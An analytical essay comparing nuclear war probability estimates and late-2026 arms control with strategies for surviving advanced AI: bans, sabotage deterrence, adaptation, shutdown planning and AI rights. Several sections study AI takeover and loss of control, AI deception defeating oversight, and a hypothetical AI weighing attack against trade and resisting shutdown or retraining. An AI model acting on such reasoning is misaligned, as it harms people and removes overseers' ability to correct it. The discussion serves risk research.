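In 2008 the American engineer Martin Hellman estimated the annual chance that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to full-scale nuclear war. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year, and relied on judgement for the other probabilities. He assumed that one in three of these events would start a crisis, that a crisis would have a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this would have a 10% to 50% chance of growing into full-scale war. Multiplying these probabilities gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year.

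Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a model of accidental war between the United States and Russia in 2013. They combined the known rate of false alarms with the chance that leaders would believe one and launch. Their central estimate of the probability of such a war was about 1% a year. The range was wide, from about 0.02% to 7%, because nobody has data on how often leaders would believe a serious alarm.

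Other estimates rely on expert opinion. A 2005 survey by the office of US senator Richard Lugar found that specialists, on average, put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29%. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert put the chance of a nuclear event killing more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5%. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, put it at 1%.

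| Estimate | Method | Event | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Chain of crisis probabilities | Full-scale war after a Cuba-type crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler | Model of false alarms | Accidental US–Russian war | About 1% (0.02% to 7%) |
| 2013 estimate cited by Beard and Bronson | Odds of 61% for 1945 to 2011 | Any nuclear war | 1.4% |
| Lugar survey | Expert opinion | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 3.4% |
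| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Expert opinion | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Forecasts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

The last four figures are the published odds spread evenly over the years they cover. The highest is about 70 times the lowest, partly because the estimates cover different events. For example, a terrorist bomb in one city counts in the Lugar survey but not in Hellman's estimate. Beard and Bronson think it is probably too early to know what the odds really were.

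A rough calculation shows how much the disagreement over the annual probability of nuclear war matters. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill a billion people. If the probability is 1% a year, the expected loss is 10 million lives a year. Conventional wars on the scale of the two world wars combined, with 80 million dead, would have to happen every eight years to kill as many people, and almost nobody expects that from abolition. If the probability is 0.1% a year, one such catastrophe every 80 years would match the expected loss, and a supporter of deterrence can reasonably fear that. The calculation also assumes that nobody rebuilds nuclear weapons during a conventional war, but Schelling expected governments to do so.

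### Arms control in late 2026

The superpowers came closest to seriously negotiating abolition in October 1986, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed it at Reykjavik. The talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile defence system, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. A year later the two men agreed to scrap a whole category of missiles, and in 1991 their countries signed the first treaty to cut strategic weapons.

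New START, the last treaty in that line, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and provided for on-site inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. It expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia offered to keep the numerical limits for another year, but Washington did not want to restrict itself while China was building up its arsenal, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

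China has about 600 warheads, the United States about 3,700 and Russia about 4,400, according to Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* puts the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They repeated the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign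 minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations, either with the United States alone or with China as well, Kommersant reported.

At the summit, Xi called for the destruction of all nuclear weapons, but China will not accept limits until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. A freeze at present levels would leave it with about a sixth of the American stockpile. Portal Obronny finds a more basic reason in China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that plans to absorb an attack and then retaliate with a fairly small force needs to hide that force, and inspectors who counted the missiles would also learn where they were. China's position is much like that of the Soviet Union in 1946, which would not open its territory to inspection while the United States was stronger.

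More modest measures may be possible. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China warn one another before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with both of the others, and China voluntarily gave notice of its Pacific missile tests in 2024 and 2026. China could also set up a permanent crisis centre like those in Washington and Moscow, which the Americans used on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that their alert was not aimed at Russia. More ambitiously, all three could voluntarily observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would be unlikely to exceed that number even with every launcher loaded, so it could probably accept the limit, but the limit would do little to slow its build-up.

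## Advanced AI: prevention, deterrence, adaptation or coexistence

Unlike nuclear weapons, superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so governments can still consider never building it, as biologists recommend for mirror bacteria. They also have options that don't apply to warheads, such as giving the system reasons to live peacefully with people.

### Four ways humanity could survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, organises these options around an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects people to survive must reject one of these premises. The paper describes two ways each premise could fail and calls them survival stories.

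| Survival story | What happens | Main challenge | Strategy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough | Heavy investment keeps producing progress, and millions of merely human-level systems might be dangerous enough | Work on lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the dangerous research | Governments disagree about the danger, and each developer gains by continuing | Use accidents to build support for a ban |
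| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that would lead it to destroy humanity | Competition over resources and control creates reasons for conflict | Alignment research, and good treatment of AI systems |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small chances of failure add up | Better tools for detecting and disabling such systems |

Alignment in this sense requires very little. An AI that cared only about mathematics, or that left to explore space, would spare humanity without sharing any human values. But developers would have no use for such a system and would try again to build one that did what they wanted, so later systems might not be indifferent to humanity.

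Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for thousands of years, so oversight has to work almost perfectly. Even if overseers kept the chance of a fatal failure to 0.01% a year, the chance of at least one over 3,000 years would be about 26%. AI could help improve the safeguards, but some new AI abilities would arrive before the safeguards against them.

The paper counts extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction. It does not count a world where AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Bostrom might well call that an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, so some of these stories count as survival only under a generous definition.

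### From four failures to a probability of doom

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, meaning that there is no technical plateau, there is no ban, alignment fails, and oversight fails. Cappelen and colleagues therefore multiply the probabilities of these failures, each conditional on the earlier ones. If each probability is 50%, the chance of doom is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25%. The table shows their other examples.

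| Chance of success | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Ban fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of doom** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ ninefold about each story but 6,561-fold about doom. Someone who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance should put doom between about 32% and 81%. (The paper gives 24% as the lower figure, but 0.75<sup>4</sup> is about 0.32.)

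The paper concludes that the chance of doom is significant, at least 5%. To put it below 5%, someone who is 80% confident of a plateau of one kind or the other must also be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work without one. This is a useful test of an optimist's view, but it does not show that the view is wrong.

The numbers are illustrative, and the last, for oversight, is the hardest to estimate. If alignment failed because systems had learned to deceive their developers, the same deception would probably defeat oversight. Lowering the alignment fan's figure for oversight from 40% to 10% raises the chance of doom from 21.6% to 32.4%. Any survival story missing from the list would lower the chance of doom. The alignment row may be the most disputed. One commentator defended alignment in a set of published responses, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied by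 pressing three of their original challenges, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

### Banning superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, have almost no confidence in alignment or oversight. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can choose the goals that result. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reasons to take the resources people live on, and its makers would get no second attempt. Their view amounts to setting the last two stories in the table to zero. This raises the ban fan's estimate of doom from 48% to 66.5%, and only a plateau can reduce it.

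Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky had already called for a moratorium whose members should be willing to destroy an outsider's "rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025).

In October 2025 a broader group signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is wide scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. They did not say how to enforce a ban. The institute's 2023 letter had asked for only a six-month pause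 in training the most powerful systems, and no leading developer stopped.

The following month, researchers at MIRI supplied some of the missing detail in a draft treaty. Its members, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The first limit is about a twentieth of what outside analysts think OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Owners would also have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, so they would need about two years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. Better algorithms would let developers do more with the same number of calculations, so the treaty would also restrict research that could undermine it.

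That restriction would be the hardest to enforce. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they would struggle to find a better algorithm, which may be only a few pages of mathematics. The ban would also lack two conditions that helped earlier bans: good substitutes and low military value.

Many officials and executives want to race to AGI instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind this view: that AI at least as capable as the best human experts is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who gets there first, and that rivals are already racing or soon will. They grant all four for the sake of argument and still think racing is a mistake, because it raises several risks, including AI takeover, misuse by the winner and a preventive war by the loser. The arguments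 for these risks rest on different assumptions, so doubting one gives little reason to doubt the rest. If five such dangers each had an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 14%, and someone who dismissed two of them would still face almost 9%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country is certain to race to build advanced AI, and that a country's own actions influence its rivals. This weakens the case for racing, which could be rational if a rival were certain to race. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone. If it could not, losing would be far less frightening, and the main reason to hurry would disappear.

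A better argument against a ban is that safety research needs powerful systems to study. Results from weak models may not hold for strong ones, and advanced AI might do some of the research. But this argument favors a slow advance, in which researchers have time to examine each system before the next one is built, over a race.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest three ways governments might come to agree to a ban: people might reason their way to one, AI systems might persuade them, or accidents might frighten them into it. An accident would be more likely to lead to a ban if it were large, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to prevent by adjusting that system. The 2026 breaches meet these criteria poorly, since they killed nobody and human error contributed. Even if an accident does change policy, its effect can fade. The Three Mile Island accident helped halt American reactor building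 for decades, but two new reactors opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

### Pacing development in 2026

Some developers came to favour slowing down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators are the easiest of the three steps for a company to take alone, but slowing the whole industry would take coordination.

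Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September, after further incidents, the company said it was pausing training of its latest models until it had more safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October. So a leading company can stop for a while without collapsing, but each pause followed trouble at OpenAI and did not bind other companies.

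In February, Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so it would continue development in a close race, when a pause would matter most.

The US government mostly declined to set limits. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) recounts that in March the White House urged Congress not to create a new federal regulator for AI and to stop the states from regulating its development. In May, Trump postponed an order on voluntary safety reviews, saying he did not want to hinder the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed a weaker version that asked some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. In one poll Ferguson cites, 76% of Americans wanted AI regulated.

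After the summer's breaches, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September. It is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported that Trump called it a promise to "self-police". A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, along with a continuing dialogue, according to Axios. These arrangements could help governments learn about a dangerous project, but they do not limit how powerful a system anyone may train.

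### Deterrence by sabotage

If governments will not agree to stop developing superintelligence, fear of one another might still deter them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A country whose laboratory built superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate its rivals, and if the laboratory lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to stop any project that comes close, and a government that expects them to do so has less reason to begin one.

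The means range from covert operations that spoil a training run to cyberattacks on data centres and, as Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Hendrycks and his colleagues want governments to explain in advance which projects would provoke which response. They also propose building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

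Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a government would attack first to prevent a rival from acquiring an advanced AI capability. This threat is more believable because sabotage might do far less damage than a nuclear war. Mistakes are also more likely, since leaders would have to judge how close a laboratory was to success.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford argues that AI lacks the clear red line on which nuclear deterrence depends. Everybody can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually, through training runs that look much alike from outside and algorithms that outsiders may not see. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, while one that acts on suspicion may start a war over an ordinary product.

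An analysis from MIRI, which represents its author's view and not the institute's, concludes that MAIM as proposed would not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Stable deterrence would require a level of progress that rivals could both observe and interrupt, and the interruption would have to prevent superintelligence, not just delay it. An attack on a data centre destroys chips, but copies of the model and the researchers' knowledge may survive elsewhere.

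Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that threats of sabotage invite military escalation. If a government hardened its AI projects against hackers and saboteurs, only missiles might reach them, so its rivals would have to threaten open war or do nothing. Measures that protect an AI company's secrets from thieves could have the same effect.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and can choose only whether to make the situation more stable. That is a good reason to prepare hotlines and inspections, but it does not make the threat of sabotage a reliable safeguard. The threat depends on leaders believing that superintelligence would bring domination. If they doubt that,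 they may have too little reason to attack, even though a laboratory could still lose control of its system.

### A détente over AI

Pre-emption might begin with Taiwan rather than a data centre. Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks China's most obvious move would be to take control of the island, where a single company makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might be able to do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging the United States to resist. Ferguson thinks such a crisis is much closer than most experts assume.

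He proposes a détente like the one that eased the Cold War in the 1970s. The United States and China would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which the company restricted in 2026 because of its hacking ability. Separately, American companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Competition law might be an obstacle, since regulators usually object when rivals agree to hold back products. The government would therefore probably have to approve the agreement or impose it.

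Ferguson argues that China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind. The Soviet Union would not seriously discuss limits until its strategic forces had caught up with America's, but if China waited, it might face an American cyberattack. China's record on nuclear arms control suggests otherwise, since it refuses limits while its arsenal is smaller. It might be more willing to limit AI if the agreement also constrained the United States, but American leaders who believe that the winner of the race will dominate the world have little reason to accept that.

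Limits on release would help against terrorists and criminals, who depend on getting models from others. But loss of control can happen before release, so a détente would also have to cover training to guard against it. The détente would then need the kind of inspection that a treaty banning superintelligence requires.

### Adapting to dangerous capabilities

Other writers accept that dangerous AI abilities will spread and try to limit the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, put resilience ahead of nonproliferation. They worry that confining powerful models to a few companies creates single points of failure, because a leak or theft would expose a society that had prepared no other defence. For many kinds of misuse, they would put the main defences near the target. Email filters, for example, can catch fraudulent messages no matter which person or AI model wrote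 them.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides adaptation measures into those that avoid, defend against and remedy harm. If someone wants to swing an election with a fake video, for example, a law against making it may deter them, quick checks by broadcasters can stop viewers from believing it, and a rule for rerunning a corrupted election can limit the damage if viewers do believe it. None of these measures requires control over which AI models exist.

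Society needs time to put these defences in place. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when the leading developers first achieve a dangerous ability and when that ability is widely available. Better algorithms keep making it cheaper to match any given model, so restrictions on the best models are useful mainly because they lengthen this buffer.

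Anthropic's handling of Mythos in 2026 came close to testing the idea. According to Ferguson, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that protects important networks. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to the model, with $100 million worth of free use, so that they could repair their software first. The company estimated that others would match the model within 6 to 18 months.

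Whether that is long enough depends on the defender. Suppose a bank can repair its systems in four months, a hospital network needs a year, and a country needs three years to build enough factories to make vaccines quickly. With a buffer of a year and a half, the bank and the hospitals would be ready in time, but the country would not. Defenders also have to repair every weakness, because an attacker needs to find only one. A dangerous ability that takes years to prepare for is therefore a stronger candidate for restriction than one that an update can neutralise.

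### Where adaptation stops working

An AI system beyond anybody's control is harder to deal with than a misused one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the definition in the International AI Safety Report 2026, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Governments can plan a response to the extremely costly cases, but no response will help if regaining control is impossible, so society has to act beforehand.

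Gruetzemacher divides recoverable losses of control into accidental and adversarial ones. In accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too quickly for people to supervise, or people come to depend on them too heavily. For these cases he would use automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that stop trading when share prices fall too fast. In adversarial loss of control, a system works against the people trying to stop it. Officials would then escalate from isolating one system to disconnecting networks and finally shutting down power, keeping each measure in place until they had removed the threat.

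The last steps could do enormous harm. Hospitals, water and food supplies all depend on electricity, and Gruetzemacher thinks a widespread shutdown could affect billions of people. A government should therefore use such a measure only if the incident threatens at least comparable damage. Suppose a long blackout would kill a million people, but without it there is a 1% chance that the system will kill a billion. The blackout would then save an expected 10 million lives, ten times as many as it would take. But if the evidence supported only a 0.05% chance, the blackout would kill twice as many people as it could be expected to save.

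Stockpiles of food and independent power for hospitals would make the decision easier, because a shutdown would do less harm. Gruetzemacher also wants to make shutdown possible, though still damaging, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible, for instance by requiring that people can physically switch off every large power source and that robots stop working without regular human authorisation. He argues that this work could start now without an agreement to slow AI down.

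His preliminary proposal leaves out how officials would detect and confirm an incident and says little about how countries would act together, though he considers both essential. Circuit breakers also suit sudden failures better than slow ones. If companies and governments gradually hand over their decisions to AI systems over twenty years, no single day's change may trigger an alarm, and by the end nobody may know how to run things without them.

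Adaptation fails when the danger arrives faster than people can prepare, when the remedy would do as much harm as the danger, or when people have lost the means to respond. Preparation can make the first two failures less likely. For the third, safety depends entirely on preventing that loss in the first place or on what the AI systems do with their power.

### Giving AI systems a reason for peace

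If powerful AI systems with different goals do emerge, people might still bargain with them, as Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They say that, by default, people and a capable AI that does not share their goals would each have reason to attack first. People would want to switch the AI off or retrain it, the AI would have reason to prevent that, and neither could trust the other's promises. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm.

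The case for making contracts with AI systems rests on safety, whether or not they can suffer. A simple promise not to harm an AI would be hard to believe, because people could break it at any time. Contracts give both sides something to lose. An AI that earns money by doing research, and can spend it on its own goals, benefits from a working economy that includes people. Many small exchanges also let each side build a reputation before much is at stake. Cappelen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their alignment story, and also suggest investing in space, because more resources would reduce the reasons for conflict.

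An AI could gain from trading with people even if it did everything better than they did. Suppose it can write 100 reports or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write only one report or make one repair. The AI gives up 10 reports for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. The AI does better to write reports and trade the person, say, five of them for each repair.

The calculation leaves out the land and energy needed to keep the worker alive. If those resources could instead run machines that made 20 repairs an hour, an AI that cared only about output would do better to replace the worker than to trade. Ferguson repeats the historian Matthew Lowenstein's comparison with horses, which multiplied for as long as people needed their strength. After engines replaced them, the number of horses on American farms fell from about 20 million to 1.6 million, and those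 that remain depend on human affection.

Unequal power weakens the bargain further. Suppose trade is worth 10 units a year to an AI, or 200 in total if it discounts the future at 5% a year, while a successful attack would gain it 300 and a failed one would leave it with nothing. The AI does better by keeping the peace as long as an attack has less than a two-thirds chance of success. The bargain therefore holds easily while the AI is weak, but once the AI is almost certain to win, only a much more valuable trade, or some commitment to the people themselves, would keep the peace.

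Rights could also speed up this change, because an AI that can own property and hire workers can accumulate the resources it needs to do without people. Governments could cap what AI systems may own, but a cap would make the bargain less valuable. Coexistence through trade is most promising while power is roughly balanced, and relying on it against a superintelligence would be reckless.

### Whether partial safety makes the failure worse

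Each of these strategies might work for a time and then fail. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that a temporary safeguard could be worse than none. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, about a metre off the ground, asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher and she would fall further.

They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

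- A safety failure will happen sooner or later. One definition they offer is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Together, the premises imply that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise they would give up. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilised instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

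An optimist rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than the danger grows. The paper argues that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires precision, which destruction does not. Even if safeguards kept pace with the dangers on average, a brief lapse could be fatal once AI systems were powerful enough.

Someone who favours mitigation rejects the second premise, because a net under the climber would make a higher fall less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues support ordinary mitigation, such as preparing medicines against a virus, but doubt that it could keep up with a system whose capacity for harm kept growing. Some harms, such as deaths, also cannot be undone.

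A third reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town. The paper accepts this when the later disasters are certain. With AI they are not, and an early disaster might frighten people into preventing a later one.

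The argument for letting an early AI disaster happen depends largely on whether it would stop the development of more dangerous AI. Suppose a safety measure would prevent an accident that kills 10,000 people, and that a later catastrophe has a 10% chance of killing a billion, an expected loss of 100 million lives. If the accident had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of bringing about a permanent ban, letting it happen would save as many lives in expectation as it took. But if the measure also lowered the chance of the later catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%, it would save a million more lives in expectation, and would be worth having unless the accident had about a 1% chance or more of bringing about the ban.

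Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well, and the calculation leaves out many other effects. For example, a government that knowingly let thousands of people die to prove a point would lose the trust it needed to enforce a ban. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues more modestly suggest preparing to use accidents and near misses to win support for restrictions. This requires honest reporting of what went wrong and is compatible with trying to prevent the next accident.

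The climbing argument applies best to safeguards that make it easier to build more powerful AI. A company that fixes a model's visible faults, for example, may attract more customers and more money to build the next one. A limit on computing power keeps the climber nearer the ground by making more powerful models harder to build. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne list hardware restrictions and a ban on some AI research among the policies that could follow from their argument.

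## How to choose between eliminating a threat and living with it

The risk of trying to eliminate a dangerous technology lasts only as long as the attempt, while the risk of keeping it recurs every year. A simple model can compare the two, but its numbers are all invented, so only the pattern in its results matters.

### A model with two options

Suppose a technology has a 0.5% chance of causing a global catastrophe each year. Governments can choose between two policies:

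- Live with it. Safeguards halve the hazard to 0.25% a year for as long as people maintain them.
- Try to eliminate it. The attempt has a 5% chance of setting off the catastrophe, for example by starting a war. If the world gets through that, there is a 60% chance that the attempt has worked, which leaves a hazard of 0.05% a year from breakout. If the attempt has failed, the hazard is back at 0.5%, because the safeguards have lapsed.

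The chance of living with the threat for 100 years without a catastrophe is 0.9975<sup>100</sup>, or about 77.9%, so the chance of a catastrophe is 22.1%. The calculation for elimination has three steps:

- The attempt works and a century passes safely: 0.6 × 0.9995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.571
- The attempt fails and a century passes safely: 0.4 × 0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.242
- Either happens, after the risk of the attempt itself: 0.95 × (0.571 + 0.242) ≈ 0.772

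Elimination then carries a 22.8% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than the chance from living with the threat. Over 200 years, elimination is safer, with a 34.5% chance compared with 39.4% for living with the threat. The risks are equal at about 112 years. Elimination becomes safer over longer periods because the world runs the 5% risk of the attempt only once, while the risk from keeping the technology accumulates.

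The ranking of the two options depends on three inputs besides the time horizon. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the options to tie.

| Input | Example | Tie over 100 years | Tie over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that elimination works | 60% | 62% | 50% |
| One-time risk of the attempt | 5% | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| Yearly hazard after success | 0.05% | 0.039% | 0.1% |

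Over 100 years, tiny changes in the inputs reverse the answer, and nobody can estimate those inputs to within a percentage point or two. Over 200 years, elimination is clearly the better choice. People who agree about every probability can therefore disagree about policy because one is planning for a lifetime and another for several centuries.

Two assumptions matter even more. The first is that governments drop their safeguards during the attempt. If they kept them, a failure would leave the hazard at 0.25% instead of 0.5%, and the chance of catastrophe over a century would drop from 22.8% to 16.2%. The second is that governments must choose once and for all. If they lived with the threat for ten years and used the time to cut the risk of the attempt from 5% to 2%, the chance of catastrophe over the century would be 20.8%, lower than under either original option.

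### What the model leaves out

The model counts only catastrophes, so it leaves out the technology's benefits. It also stops at the first catastrophe, although people can learn from a disaster they survive. A mistaken ban is easier to correct than an extinction, provided someone can lift the ban, but lifting it would not bring back people who died because they lacked the technology.

The model also does not show who bears the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver at a rising drawbridge who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of death. The passengers would refuse, but the driver at least asked them, which the heads of AI companies have not done with the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Häggström concedes that medical consent does not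 transfer easily to such cases, because no large project could go ahead if every person had a veto.

Häggström also discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson's own figure is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, since the risk accumulates with every release. Developers may also accept more danger than the public would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that actors who care mainly about their own survival have reason to take riskier gambles than would be best for humanity, and warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk.

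Finally, someone has to enforce elimination, and enforcement could lead to a permanent tyranny. If such a tyranny counts as a catastrophe, a 7.5% chance of it would cancel the advantage of elimination in the 200-year example. The comparison has to include the concentration of power under both options. Living with a threat can concentrate power too, as it does when a president alone may order a nuclear launch, or when safety rules confine powerful AI to a few companies.

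### The argument for acceptance

Some writers think the lost benefits decide the matter. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds*, an essay of May 2026, makes the case for both nuclear weapons and AI, which it classes together as technologies with huge benefits and a high risk of extinction. Its argument has four steps:

1. The technology saves, or will save, an enormous number of lives.
2. Giving it up would forfeit those lives.
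3. The loss would be about as large as the catastrophe that people fear, and would come sooner.
4. People should therefore keep the technology and put off the catastrophe for as long as they can.

For nuclear weapons, the first step relies on the claim that deterrence has prevented a third world war. Quillette adds that the long peace allowed the population to grow by six billion and wealth to increase vastly. But historians cannot say how many wars the bomb prevented, and population and trade would have grown whatever caused the peace.

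The third step fails on Quillette's own figures. The essay suggests that a non-nuclear world war might kill more than 90 million people, and that a nuclear war could kill billions. If a nuclear war killed two billion, the expected deaths would match only if abolition made a conventional world war about 22 times as likely as nuclear war is now. Deterrence may still be the better policy because abolition might not last, but that is a different argument.

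The case for living with the threat is stronger for AI. An essay in Quillette estimates that stopping progress towards superintelligence could soon cause more than a billion deaths, mostly because cures would go undiscovered. The essay cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and a trial in which a Microsoft system diagnosed 85% of cases correctly and doctors 20%. If superintelligence would save a billion people, giving it up would cause as many deaths in the present population, on average, as a one-in-eight chance of extinction.

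The weak point is the assumption about what would happen without superintelligence. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ban would lead to a billion deaths in about 160 years. Medicine would also keep improving. Quillette's most personal example is sickle-cell anaemia, which killed the author's cousin, but regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment for it in 2023. AlphaFold already exists, and a ban on superintelligence need not affect it. Quillette argues that stopping superintelligence would stunt AI in general. That is partly right, because the most capable diagnostic systems run on general language models, and a limit on training would hold those back.

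It also matters whether the benefit is longer life or more wealth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents an economic model in which AI raises living standards by 10% a year but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. In this model, society should keep using AI as long as a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, is worth less than the growth rate divided by the risk. A year of life in the United States is worth about six years of consumption. At a 1% risk the ratio is 10, so society should continue, but at a 2% risk it is 5, so society should stop at once.

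How long society should run the AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If each doubling of income is worth the same, society should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a common assumption that extra income loses its value faster, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. Jones finds that even infinite wealth would not justify much danger under that assumption. Longer lives could, because the gain would then be of the same kind as the loss. The trillions of dollars Quillette cites therefore only weakly support accepting the risk, and the argument depends on the medical benefits.

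### Bostrom on timing

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the medical argument much more carefully. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart patient, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe.

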